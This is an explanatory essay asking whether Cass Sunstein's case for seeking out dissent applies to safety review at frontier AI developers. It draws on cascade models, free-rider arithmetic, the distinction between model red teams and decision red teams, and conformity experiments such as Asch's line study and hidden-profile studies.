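# Does Sunstein's case for seeking out dissent apply to safety review inside frontier AI developers?

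## Sunstein's claim and how AI developers review safety

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They must decide whether each new model is safe enough to keep training, to use inside the company and to release to the public. In a safety review, people at the company examine evidence about the model's dangers and then advise or decide on those steps. The people who decide depend on other employees to pass on much of that evidence. For example, an engineer may have run a test, a researcher may have read through the model's odd answers, and a security specialist may know which safeguard is only half built.

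Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, has written for more than two decades about what groups lose when their members don't share what they know. Under President Obama, he ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. His main book on the subject came out in 2003, before any of the three companies above existed, and he had courts, juries, governments and ordinary firms in mind. Whether his argument applies to safety review is an open question.

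### The claim

Sunstein (2003), in *Why Societies Need Dissent*, argued that organisations and nations do better when they welcome dissent, and that corporations, legislatures and even presidents tend to blunder when they do not. The argument has four steps:

1. The members of a group hold different information.
2. Social pressure leads some of them to hide part of it.
3. The group decides without that part and makes mistakes it could have avoided.
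4. So leaders, corporations and committees should seek out dissent, which is more than tolerating it when it turns up.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. In an earlier paper, *Conformity and Dissent*, Sunstein (2002) gave two reasons why people go along with others: what others do is evidence about what is right, and most people want to keep others' good opinion. Either motive can silence one person after another until the whole group repeats a view that few of its members checked. Sunstein's favourite illustration is the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy authorised in 1961. In a September 2003 talk on the book, Sunstein recalled that Arthur Schlesinger, who sat in on the discussions, kept his doubts to himself to avoid looking timid, and that others present later admitted to doing the same.

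The fourth step follows from a mismatch between the interests of individuals and those of the group. The Whistle (2004), the newsletter of Whistleblowers Australia, quotes the book's briefest statement of it: "Much of the time, dissenters benefit others, while conformists benefit themselves." If that is right, a group that waits for objections will get too few of them, because the person who objects bears the burden while everyone else benefits, so the institution has to change the incentives. In a passage from his later book *Conformity* that Econlib quotes, Sunstein says that well-run institutions promote dissent mostly for their own sake, and only partly to protect dissenters' rights.

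The four steps don't require the dissenter to be right, since a mistaken objection can still bring out a fact that the group lacked. They don't require threats either. In the 2003 talk Sunstein said, following John Stuart Mill, that much of the pressure to conform comes from ordinary expectations about how a loyal member behaves, not from the law. He read the new report on a NASA shuttle disaster the same way, saying that people with safety doubts felt embarrassed to raise them. (He called it the Challenger report, but the report released that summer was about the loss of Columbia.) A company can therefore promise open debate in writing and punish no one, yet still have employees who keep their doubts to themselves.

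Stories like these are weak evidence. Each starts from a known disaster and looks back for people who kept quiet, and nobody counts the meetings where people kept quiet and things went fine. Sunstein saw part of this problem. Discussing like-minded groups that talk themselves into more extreme positions, he said that the easy cases are those where we have independent reason to think the outcome was wrong. Without such a reason, we can fault only the procedure. Most safety decisions about AI models seem to be of this second kind. If a company releases a model and nothing terrible follows, the review may have been good, the danger may have been small, or the harm may not have happened yet.

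### Knowledge falsification

Timur Kuran, an economist and political scientist at Duke University, named what happens in the second step. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he coined "knowledge falsification" for misrepresenting what one knows because of perceived social pressure, which can be partly imaginary. A better-known related term is "preference falsification". Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes Kuran's definition of it as choosing a public preference that differs from one's private one. In *Preference Falsification*, Sunstein (2025) recounts a pure case from his own Senate confirmation, when a senator assured him that he would be great at the job and that the senator would, of course, vote against him.

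Knowledge falsification and preference falsification often go together, since a person who hides what he wants usually has to hide his reasons too. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, distinguish them using the example of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where a buried chemical dump set off a national alarm in the late 1970s. Officials falsify knowledge if they endorse reports of a huge threat there while knowing of data that make the reports suspect. They also falsify a preference if they applaud a relocation plan that they privately find ludicrous.

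At an AI developer, an evaluator who tells reviewers that a test ran cleanly, knowing that it broke down halfway, is falsifying knowledge, while a manager who backs a release she privately opposes is falsifying a preference. Falsifying knowledge is probably worse for a safety review, because other reviewers can reach a sound decision without knowing how the manager feels, but they have no way to know about a test failure that no one mentioned.

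Kuran and Sunstein count outright lying as the extreme form, but they also include suppressing a doubt about a report's accuracy and presenting mild concern as intense fear, or the reverse. In a company full of technical people, the milder forms seem more likely, such as softening an adjective in a summary or moving a caveat to an appendix.

In the Love Canal case, the pressure pushed people to overstate a danger. Knowledge falsification can go in either direction, and Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill in front of sceptical advisers and then plays it up for reporters. A launch date and a competitor would push an AI developer's staff to understate risks. Inside a safety team, whose members often took the job because they worry about AI, the pressure could run the other way, and the person with awkward information might be the one who thinks that a feared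 capability is harmless. The argument therefore supports inviting dissent from people who think a risk is overstated as well as from those who are worried.

The remedy in the 1999 article also differed from the one in the 2003 book. To address public alarm about small risks, Kuran and Sunstein proposed shielding civil servants from popular demands for regulation, adding peer review, and putting reliable risk information on a public website. They worried that too many people were saying the same thing on too little evidence. So the diagnosis does not by itself imply that a group should seek out dissent. That advice fits when a few people inside the group have the missing information and would share it if speaking up were easier.

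### What a safety review looks like

Procedures vary by company but follow a similar outline. First, staff and sometimes outsiders test whether the model can do dangerous things, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it acts against its operators' instructions, and how well the safeguards hold. A review body, which may be a committee or a senior official with advisers, weighs the testers' written findings, may ask for more work, and makes a recommendation. Executives then decide whether to approve the next step, approve it with conditions, delay it or stop it. The board of directors may oversee the process, sometimes with the power to intervene and sometimes only by receiving a summary.

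The material shrinks at each handover. A tester may have read several hundred of the model's answers, but the review body gets a report, the executives get a briefing, and the board may get a page. Some loss is unavoidable, because no chief executive can read everything. But executives and board members can't tell from a summary alone whether someone shortened it honestly or slanted it under pressure. Sunstein described the general problem in an interview that accompanied *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from *Wiser*, his 2015 book with the psychologist Reid Hastie. He said that group members often have a lot of information that the group doesn't get because they do not tell their leaders. One reason he gave is that leaders who prize consensus discourage bad news.

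Developers also have to act on what testers find. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) want organisations to track each issue, rank it by risk, fix it, and then verify that the fix has not created a new problem. Without this process, they argue, testing is only for show. They draw on experience in cybersecurity and offer no measurements, but the point is hard to dispute, because a concern that never reaches the review body cannot affect its decision.

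### Two meanings of "red team"

An AI company asked how it challenges its own conclusions will probably mention "red teams". The term covers two quite different jobs, and only one has much to do with Sunstein's case for dissent.

Majumdar and colleagues trace the term "red team" to war games in the Prussian army of the early nineteenth century, which used blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy's. American analysts kept the colours for simulations of the Cold War. Computer security specialists then adopted the practice of having someone play the attacker, while military and intelligence organisations also began using red teams to challenge their own plans.

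A *model red team* is a group of people who attack an AI model to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. This is what most people in the industry mean by "red team". NIST, the US government's standards institute, gives a matching definition in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*: structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation.

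A *decision red team* is a group of people whose job is to build the strongest case against a plan or conclusion. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) similarly defines a red team as a team that analyses and challenges an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions. The Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq war found that the government stated the intelligence about weapons of mass destruction with more certainty than it merited, and the ministry thinks there is a strong argument that red teaming would have produced a sounder analysis. No one can test that, but the example illustrates the job of a decision red team, because the fault lay in what officials concluded from the intelligence as well as in the intelligence itself.

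Sunstein and Hastie make nearly the same distinction between two basic forms of red teaming. In one, the red team plays the adversary and tries to defeat the main team in a simulated mission. In the other, it argues against the proposal. Red teaming of AI models descends from the adversary form.

Suppose a model red team, which tests the model itself, tries two thousand times to get usable instructions for a nerve agent and succeeds four times. The company's draft conclusion says that the safeguards are adequate. A decision red team would challenge that conclusion. It would ask why four is a small number, whether a determined attacker would stop at two thousand attempts, whether the testers knew any chemistry, and who chose the threshold and whether they chose it before or after seeing the result.

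Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies still attack finished models but have largely dropped the critical review of projects. They say red teaming began as such a review, within the process of approving a project, and that attacking a finished model misses that purpose. They want red teams to work from the start, asking whether the project needs AI at all and what the system must never do.

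The decision red team directly addresses Sunstein's problem because it questions reasoning that the group has left unchallenged. The model red team supplies it with facts, without which it would have little to argue from. But a company can employ a hundred model red-teamers and still have nobody whose job is to say that the release decision is wrong. Model red-teamers can also soften their findings, since they are employees like any others. The decision red team needs to be able to talk to them, because if it works from the same polished summary as the executives, it will miss whatever the summary left out.

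### Three ways a review can fail

Suppose a developer releases a model that can help a moderately skilled person break into a water utility's control system, and someone uses it to do that. What went wrong inside the company could have at least three explanations.

In the first, the ability appears only when a user gives the model the manual for a particular pump controller, and no tester thought to try this. This is an *undiscovered hazard*, a danger that nobody in the organisation has noticed.

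In the second story a test engineer did try it and saw it work twice. By then the draft report rated the risk as low, the launch was on Thursday, and the engineer's manager had told the executives to expect no surprises. The engineer logged the runs as inconclusive. This is an *unvoiced concern*, meaning that someone has noticed the danger but has not reported it to the people who decide.

In the third, the engineer reports the result in full, and the review body recommends a month's delay. The chief executive reads the recommendation, judges that the risk is small and that falling behind a rival would be a serious setback, and releases the model on Thursday. This is an *overruled concern*, a danger that the decision-makers have heard about but proceed despite. Overruling a concern need not be a mistake at the time. Somebody has to weigh risks against benefits, and a review that gave every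 objector a veto would approve almost nothing.

Sunstein's remedy addresses the second story. If the company had made it easy, or even rewarding, for the engineer to speak, it might have decided differently. The obvious remedies for the first story are better tests, more time and testers with other kinds of expertise. Seeking out dissent helps little there. The main exception is a hazard that employees can recognize only by combining what they know. For example, one employee might know that the model reads technical manuals unusually well, and another that utilities publish theirs. Neither fact looks alarming alone, so nobody has noticed the danger, but open discussion might reveal it.

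More candour does almost nothing in the third story, because the decision-maker already had the information. A change in who decides, what they stand to gain, or what the law allows could change the outcome. Overruling concerns could still make people less candid later, since an engineer who has watched two colleagues lose arguments of this kind may not bother to raise a concern.

The value of Sunstein's advice to an AI developer depends partly on which of these failures is common there, and that is hard to find out. Overruled concerns leave memos, and sometimes an angry employee resigns and talks to a journalist, but unvoiced concerns leave almost no evidence. After an accident, an outsider could not tell an unvoiced concern from an undiscovered hazard unless somebody admitted to having known. Public disputes at AI developers will therefore tend to make overruled concerns look more common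 relative to unvoiced ones than they are, by an unknown amount.

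## The theory of why informed people stay silent

Sunstein's *Conformity and Dissent* describes two motives for conformity. *Informational influence* means following others because their words or acts are evidence of what is true, and *reputational influence* means following them to keep their good opinion or avoid punishment. A security researcher who suspects that a model's safeguards are weak may say nothing after three colleagues call them adequate. She may have decided that she misread her results, or she may still think she is right but want to avoid an argument. Sunstein's 2005 article *Group Judgments* applies the same two influences to groups that talk before they decide, and includes disapproval from supervisors as well as peers among the things people fear.

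A researcher may stay silent because she fears the consequences of objecting, or because she has talked herself out of her doubt. Her manager can't tell which, because both look like agreement. The remedies differ, though, since a promise that nobody will suffer for objecting does little in the second case.

### How a cascade starts

One person's silence can lead the next to stay silent, even if nobody is afraid. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, defined an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice, after seeing what others did, is to copy them regardless of his own information. Everyone in their model is rational and wants the right answer. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, work through the simplest version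 with characters called Ann, Bob and Carol, which is easy to adapt to a safety review.

An AI model is either safe or dangerous, with equal probability. Each reviewer privately runs one test, which gives the right answer two times in three. They announce their verdicts in turn, and everyone hears the verdicts but not the test results.

Ann has only her own test to go on, so she announces its result, say "safe". If Bob's test also came out safe, he agrees. If it came out dangerous, the two tests cancel out and he has no reason to prefer either answer, so we assume he goes with his own result. So if Bob also says "safe", Carol knows both tests came out safe.

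Carol's test says "dangerous". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells her how to combine the three results. A safe model produces a "safe" result with probability 2/3 and a dangerous model does so with probability 1/3, so each "safe" result doubles the odds that the model is safe. Each "dangerous" result halves them. Starting from even odds, she gets:

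1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2

The odds are 2 to 1 that the model is safe, so Carol says "safe". She would have said the same if her test had agreed with the others, so Dan, who speaks next, learns nothing about her test from her verdict. He is therefore in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him, which means that an approval signed by a hundred people can still rest on only two tests.

A cascade is wrong 1 time in 5, whenever it begins. Ann's and Bob's tests are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, their verdicts cancel, and Carol decides as if she were first. Adding reviewers doesn't lower this error rate, and after ten reviewers, fewer than 2% of lines are still without a cascade.

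If 11 reviewers share their test results and go with the majority, they will be wrong about 12% of the time. With 21 reviewers, that falls to about 6%, and it keeps falling as the group grows.

The rate of wrong cascades depends on how reviewers break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues usually assume that a tied reviewer tosses a coin. Their formula then gives a wrong cascade 29% of the time, because Carol can't be sure that Bob's "safe" reflects his test rather than a coin toss. If Bob slightly overrates his own test and always follows it, while later reviewers still toss coins, the rate drops to 24%. Bob's overconfidence helps everyone from Carol onwards, which is an argument for including a reviewer who is slightly too sure of his own judgment.

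If the first speaker is slightly better informed than the others, the whole group can end up relying on that one person's information. Suppose Ann speaks first and her test is right 70% of the time, while everyone else's is right 67% of the time. Bob should defer to her even when his test disagrees, and so should all the others. This is a reason for senior people to speak last. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority. Even with this order, cascades tend to form quickly unless each later speaker knows more than all the earlier ones combined.

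| How the reviewers decide | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 33% |
| In turn, the first speaker slightly better informed | 30% |
| In turn, tied reviewers toss a coin | 29% |
| In turn, tied reviewers follow their own test | 20% |
| Majority of 11 pooled tests | 12% |
| Majority of 21 pooled tests | 6% |

### How much disclosure would gain

Every cascade in the table does better than one person alone, and Carol is right to copy, given what she can see. Sunstein accepts in *Conformity and Dissent* that conformity is often sensible for someone with little information, and that people in a cascade need not do worse than people who each decide for themselves. He claims they would do better still if they disclosed what they knew. For eleven reviewers, disclosure would lower the error rate from 20% to 12%, a worthwhile but modest improvement.

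The gain from pooling people's views depends on their evidence being independent. In a safety review, eleven people may have read the same evaluation report, and if the report is wrong, they will all be wrong. Pooling their views then adds almost nothing. The case for inviting more people to speak is much stronger when they have run different tests or seen different evidence.

Assuming even starting odds probably understates the cascade. If a developer's earlier models caused no disaster, everyone might start at 4 to 1 in favour of safety. A "dangerous" test result would then lower Ann's odds only to 2 to 1, so she would still say "safe". The other reviewers would do the same, so no verdict would reveal a test result. If the starting odds were correct, one model in five would be dangerous, and the reviewers would approve every model.

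Real reviewers can also talk about their reasons, and if everyone could see every test, the line would eventually settle on the right answer. But in a version from Bikhchandani and colleagues where each person sees the test of the person just before, wrong cascades still form and can last forever. They add that in practice people often pass on one or two reasons and leave out the rest of what they have heard.

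Asking reviewers for a finer answer than yes or no can reveal more of what they know. If they had to state a probability, Carol would put the chance of safety at 67% if her test was contrary and 89% if it was favourable, so Dan could work out which result she had. But adding a single middle option can make things worse. In one variant, a reviewer's loss grows with the square of the error and tests are right 70% of the time. If Ann is offered a halfway answer, she picks it whatever her test says, because it protects her from a large error. Reviewers might well do the same on a form that offers "low", "medium" and "high" risk.

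This theory concerns questions with a right answer. In *Group Judgments*, Sunstein limited himself to such questions for simplicity, and argued that groups that get facts wrong will probably do badly on disputed values too. A safety review involves both facts and values. Reviewers can test whether a safeguard blocked an attack, but pooling test results will not settle how much risk to accept for an earlier launch.

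### The decision to speak

The cascade model doesn't explain why Carol would leave out her own test result. She could still say "safe" with the group, as her best guess, and add that her test came out the other way. Dan would then have the missing evidence.

Sunstein's answer is that silence lets people free-ride on what others reveal, since whoever speaks bears the cost alone. The choice can be put as an inequality. A person speaks if

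q × b > c

where q is the chance that speaking changes the outcome for the better, b is what the better outcome is worth to the speaker, and c is the personal cost of speaking. The group as a whole gains whenever q × B > c, where B is what the better outcome is worth to everyone together. Because B is usually far larger than b, there are many cases in which speaking would be good for the group and a bad bargain for the speaker.

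In an invented example, the security researcher thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that her doubt will change the decision. Avoiding a bad release would be worth $20,000 to her, counting her shares and her conscience, and $40 million to the company. Her expected gain from speaking is therefore $1,000, while the company's is $2 million. If she expects a reputation for being difficult to cost her more than $1,000 over her career, she keeps quiet. Some people will speak anyway, because they give more weight to conscience or have another job lined up, but a company that relies on them depends on having been lucky enough to hire them.

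Osborne, Rosenthal and Stewart (2018), in *Information aggregation with costly reporting*, prove that the problem is hard to eliminate even when everybody wants the same outcome. In their model, each person has a private piece of evidence, and a moderator makes the best choice given what people report and who stays silent. Nobody lies or ignores a report. The only obstacle is the cost of reporting, expressed as a fraction of what a correct decision is worth to the person reporting.

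In a large group, only people with extreme evidence report it. Someone with a mildly worrying result expects a colleague to have a more decisive one, so she stays silent. The expected number of reports stays below a fixed limit however large the group, and the decision is wrong with a probability of about c in one of the two possible states of the world. If errors were rarer than that, no single report could improve the decision enough to justify the burden of making it, and people would stop reporting.

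Suppose a developer treats silence as approval when deciding whether to release a model, and the burden of speaking up is a tenth of what the right decision is worth to the speaker. Then almost every safe model is released, and so is about one dangerous model in ten, even if the developer hires another thousand testers.

A group can get informed people to report in two ways. The first is to charge those who stay silent and pay those who report, until the net cost of reporting is tiny. Osborne and colleagues note that a manager who controls salaries can do this. The second is to name a few people who must report, and to commit to making the wrong choice if any of them fails to. No company would promise to release a dangerous model if an evaluator failed to report, but refusing to release any model until every named person has reported would probably have much of the same effect.

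In *Collective Silence and Individual Voice*, Parson, Zeckhauser and Coglianese (2002) argue that the penalty for speaking up comes from how others respond. It falls most heavily on the first to speak, who is conspicuous and easy to single out, and it shrinks as others join. Defending the first speaker is also risky, since colleagues may assume the defender shares the view. Even slight embarrassment can be enough to keep people quiet when they aren't sure of their facts, which is how the two influences work together. Carol already half believes that her test was wrong, so it takes very little to stop her mentioning it. Parson and his colleagues propose rewarding early speakers, or at least reducing the penalty they expect.

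Parson and colleagues also describe groups that gain from silence, which complicates Sunstein's argument. Makers of hair sprays containing vinyl chloride decided against switching to a costlier alternative because regulators and litigants would have inferred from the switch that the makers had discovered a health risk. An AI developer could be in a similar position if a written warning might later help a plaintiff. A product team can also gain from silence that harms the company as a whole. The free-rider argument explains why people fail to give their group information that would benefit it. When the group benefits from not having the information, or from not having it in writing, the people who would have to introduce better incentives for speaking up will resist doing so.

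### How silence feeds on itself

Speaking out is riskier when few others have done so, so silence can sustain itself. Kuran (1989) developed this idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why major revolutions surprise people. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which helps keep the opposition looking weak. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can then cause a seemingly unshakeable government to lose its support.

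In this theory, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must object before they will. Suppose five engineers privately doubt a safeguard. One would object if one other person already had, and the others would need two, three, four and five people to object first. Nobody starts, so their manager sees a unanimous team. Then a new colleague joins who habitually objects. Her objection prompts the engineer who needed one, their two objections prompt the next, and by the end of the meeting all five have spoken, though none has changed their mind about the safeguard.

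If the engineer who needed two people to object first instead needs three, the new colleague objects, one engineer joins her, and the rest stay quiet. The manager sees two malcontents. Private opinion is the same in both teams, which is why nobody can infer it from the meeting, and why a silence can collapse suddenly, though this isn't typical.

People who hide their views have a reason to speak up when they get the chance. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people who falsify their preferences dislike doing it and are worse off for it. Someone who didn't mind pretending would have no threshold and would keep pretending however many others had stopped.

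Reputational silence should therefore respond to different things than an informational cascade does. The cascade among Ann, Bob and Carol rests on two tests, so one more public test with a bad result could break it. The odds would fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the next reviewer whose own test was also bad would be at even odds and free to say so. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this fragility with situations in which people punish deviants, where the common behaviour is much more robust. The five engineers already doubt the safeguard, so another worrying test would tell them little, but a visible ally might be enough to get them to speak up.

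Long silences can also cause objections to be lost. Kuran argues in *Private Truths, Public Lies* that this happens because newcomers learn only what their elders feel safe to tell them. His examples concern whole societies and generations, but the loss could happen much faster in a company where people change jobs every few years. If an engineer who kept quiet about a weak safeguard leaves, her replacement inherits the approved report without learning of the weakness.

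### What must be true of an AI developer

The theory shows how informed people could stay silent. It can't show that they do so at any particular company. For Sunstein's argument to apply to an AI developer's safety review, three things must be true:

1. Relevant information is dispersed among people who do not all know the same things.
2. Some of them withhold part of it from those who decide.
3. The decision-makers would act on that information if they had it.

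Staff at these companies do different jobs, so they probably know different things, though the extent of this will vary. Where every reviewer relies on the same few tests, the company needs to add tests before it seeks more dissent.

It is harder to establish that people withhold information. In Osborne and colleagues' model, information is dispersed and the decision-maker makes full use of whatever she hears, yet people still hold back. So a chief executive who listens can't infer that she is hearing everything. But the loss is also limited in this model. If speaking up has almost no downside for staff, they withhold almost nothing that would change the decision, and a campaign to encourage dissent would add little.

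Whether decision-makers would act depends partly on how far their aims differ from those of the people who inform them. Banerjee and Somanathan's *A Simple Model of Voice* finds that in fairly uniform groups, the members whose views are farthest from the leader's have the strongest incentive to provide information, which tends to moderate the leader's decisions. In large, divided groups whose leaders can't identify individual members, very little information gets through, and what does pushes decisions towards the extremes. This is a difficulty for anonymous reporting, which makes speaking up less risky (lowering c in the inequality) but hides the source. An executive who can't tell whether a warning came from a habitual alarmist or the most cautious engineer may give it less weight, which would lower q.

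The second and third conditions are also connected, because overruling concerns can lead staff to stop voicing them. When staff expect executives to release a model whatever they hear, q is close to zero and even a minor downside to speaking up keeps them quiet. Protecting them from retaliation would change little, because they believe, perhaps correctly, that nobody will act on what they say. An outsider who found their unvoiced concerns might mistakenly conclude that they were afraid.

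## Laboratory experiments on conformity and withheld information

Experimenters can detect withheld information more easily than executives, who rarely find out what an employee knew and left out, because experimenters decide what each participant knows and can compare it with what that person says. Sunstein relies heavily on such experiments. In most of them, students in a room with strangers answer questions about lines, coloured balls or imaginary candidates, so the results don't apply directly to a safety review.

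### Lines on a card

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one worked for the experimenter, and those students all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. People who match the lines alone are wrong less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students who faced a unanimous wrong majority went along with it 36.8% of the time.

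The subjects gave the right answer the other 63% of the time. About a quarter of them never yielded, others yielded nearly every time, and individuals tended to be consistent from round to round. A review body's candour may therefore depend a good deal on who sits on it.

Asch interviewed the students afterwards, and they described both influences that Sunstein distinguishes. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Others thought that seeing the lines differently revealed a defect they had to hide. Some suspected that the rest were just following the first speaker, but gave the wrong answer anyway. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done it, so a company that asks its staff how often they hold back will probably get too low a figure.

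A few people can create this pressure. Students erred 3.6% of the time when one person opposed them, 13.6% with two opponents, and 31.8% with three. Larger majorities, up to 15 people, raised the error rate little further. In a review meeting, three early approvals might be enough to pressure the remaining reviewers to agree.

Students made a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room, an ally, gave correct answers. Errors also fell, to 9%, in a version where the majority chose a moderately wrong line and a lone dissenter chose a worse one. This supports Sunstein's view that a mistaken objection can still be useful. When an ally gave correct answers for six rounds and then joined the majority, errors rose to about the level of students who had never had an ally. They rose less when the ally left the room for an appointment instead.

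Later experimenters have mostly found the same thing, with somewhat lower error rates. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 results from experiments of this type. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports their average error rate for the 44 strict replications as 25%. Franzen and Mader also repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus and found an error rate of 33%. Participants also conformed 38% of the time on political statements, such as whether trade unions should have more power, where no answer is plainly wrong. Intelligence didn't clearly predict who would conform, and neither did any personality trait they measured except openness to experience. A developer therefore can't expect to solve the problem by hiring clever people.

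### Paying people to be right

A student loses nothing by misjudging a line, but a bad safety decision could do serious harm, so people might conform less when the answer matters. When Franzen and Mader paid some participants for correct answers, the error rate fell from 33% to 25%.

Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, found that the effect of financial incentives on conformity depends on how hard the task is. In their first study, 90 people did eyewitness tasks, such as picking a man out of a line-up, alongside two confederates who gave the same wrong answer. Some participants could win $20 by scoring in the top 12%. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but raised it when the task was hard.

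Franzen and Mader point out that chance could have produced this difference, since the 90 participants were spread over four conditions. But Baron and colleagues found the increase on hard tasks again in a second study, which makes chance less likely. Other experiments on pay have had conflicting results. Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people online the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions, and paying for correct answers made people choose the popular answer more often. Fujita and Mori found that conformity disappeared when they paid people individually, but only ten people were in that condition.

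The pattern makes sense if pay affects the two influences differently. A prize gives people who can see the right answer a reason to put up with embarrassment, but people who can't see it will look for evidence, including other people's answers. On trivia questions, copying the popular answer may even be their best strategy.

Some questions in a safety review resemble the easy task, such as whether a filter blocked a particular attack. Others are much harder, such as whether a model's new skill will matter once millions of people can use it. On those, reviewers who care deeply about getting the answer right may defer to their colleagues more than reviewers who don't.

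### Urns and bonuses

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) turned the cascade model into a game with the same rules and odds as the example of Ann, Bob and Carol. The experimenter secretly picked one of two urns, one holding two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, the other holding the reverse. Participants drew a ball instead of running a test, and each earned money for guessing the urn correctly. Cascades formed, including some on the wrong urn. *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets (or Hayek's Challenge to Habermas)* (Sunstein, 2006) notes that 72% of the participants followed Bayes's rule, so much of the copying was a reasonable response to what people had heard.

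Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, kept the game and changed what people earned money for. Sunstein gives the resulting figures in *Conformity and Dissent*:

| What earns money | Rounds with a cascade |
|---|---|
| Guessing correctly oneself | over 77% |
| Belonging to a group whose majority guesses correctly | 39% |
| Mostly, guessing the same as the majority | nearly 97% |

Paying people for a correct majority works because a person who copies adds nothing to the majority's accuracy. If she instead announces what her own ball suggests, she gives everyone after her information to use, and she earns money if they use it well. Sunstein blames silence on a mismatch between the individual's interest and the group's. The pay scheme aligned the two, so nobody had to be brave or public-spirited to disclose what they knew.

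Employees of AI developers often hold shares in the company, so they too share the gains if it decides well. But the share price may rise soon after a release, long before anybody learns whether the release was safe, and it won't fully reflect harm to people outside the company. In a large firm, one reviewer's objection also has to change the company's total value by a much larger amount before the value of her own shares changes noticeably.

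A bonus for launching by a certain date is worse, because it pays for one answer whether or not that answer is correct. In the earlier example, avoiding a bad release was worth $20,000 to the security researcher. If a successful objection also cost her a $30,000 launch bonus, she would lose $10,000 overall and have a financial reason to stay quiet, even if all her colleagues welcomed objections. Promotion decisions that depend on the opinions of colleagues who want to launch can have a similar effect, because they reward agreement much as Hung and Plott's last scheme did. None of the urn players had a launch bonus, so this is an inference from how they responded to pay in general. It suggests a developer should look at how it pays reviewers before spending much on encouraging them to speak up.

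The urn experiments are less helpful to Sunstein in another respect, because people in them copy others too little. Weizsäcker (2008), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 of these experiments and found that the average player went against her own ball only when the odds that it was misleading were better than 2 to 1, though anything better than even odds should have been enough. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argued that part of this reluctance to copy came from how Weizsäcker estimated the value of each choice. Using largely the same data, 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, they put the threshold at a 61% chance that one's own ball was misleading, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. Players copied 60% of the time when copying was the better choice, and followed their own ball 92% of the time when that was better.

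The two analyses agree on the direction of the bias but not its size. Like Bob's overconfidence in the earlier example, the bias helps everyone who guesses later. If reviewers at AI developers behave the same way, purely informational cascades are probably a smaller danger than the theory implies. However, unlike employees, the urn players had almost no reputation to protect.

### Facts that only one person has

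A group can also lose information even when its members aren't afraid to speak and don't copy each other. In the invented review below, four people must decide whether to release a model. All four know the same three reassuring facts, and each also knows one worrying fact that the others don't.

| Fact | Tester | Security specialist | Engineer | Policy analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses direct requests for malware (reassuring) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
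| The previous model caused no known harm (reassuring) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Outside testers found nothing serious (reassuring) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Refusals become rarer in long conversations (worrying) | ✓ | | | |
| Misuse monitoring doesn't cover one large customer (worrying) | | ✓ | | |
| The final version skipped some of the tests (worrying) | | | ✓ | |
| Criminals already trade tricks that beat the old safeguards (worrying) | | | | ✓ |

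Each person sees three reasons to release the model and one to delay it, and so favours release if every fact counts equally. Together they have four reasons to delay and three to release. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a decision in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked groups of four to choose among three candidates in a simulated election, where the full set of facts clearly favoured Candidate A. In *The dangers of deliberation*, Nielsen quotes Sunstein's account of the results. When every member had most of the facts about each candidate, 67% favoured A before the discussion and 85% afterwards. When the experimenters divided A's strengths among the members, so that the facts everyone shared favoured the other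 two candidates, fewer than 25% favoured A before the discussion and even fewer did afterwards.

Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose that anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it during a meeting. A fact that all four people know will come up with probability

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

and a fact that one person knows will come up with probability 0.30. The chance that all four of the worrying facts in the table come up is 0.3⁴, which is less than 1%. Inviting four more people who know only the reassuring facts would raise the first figure to 94% and leave the second where it was. Groups also tend to repeat the shared facts once someone has mentioned them, which gives them extra weight.

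This result has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. *Consilience* (2026) summarises their finding that groups discussed shared information much more than unique information and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full facts. Lu and colleagues put the difference at a factor of about eight.

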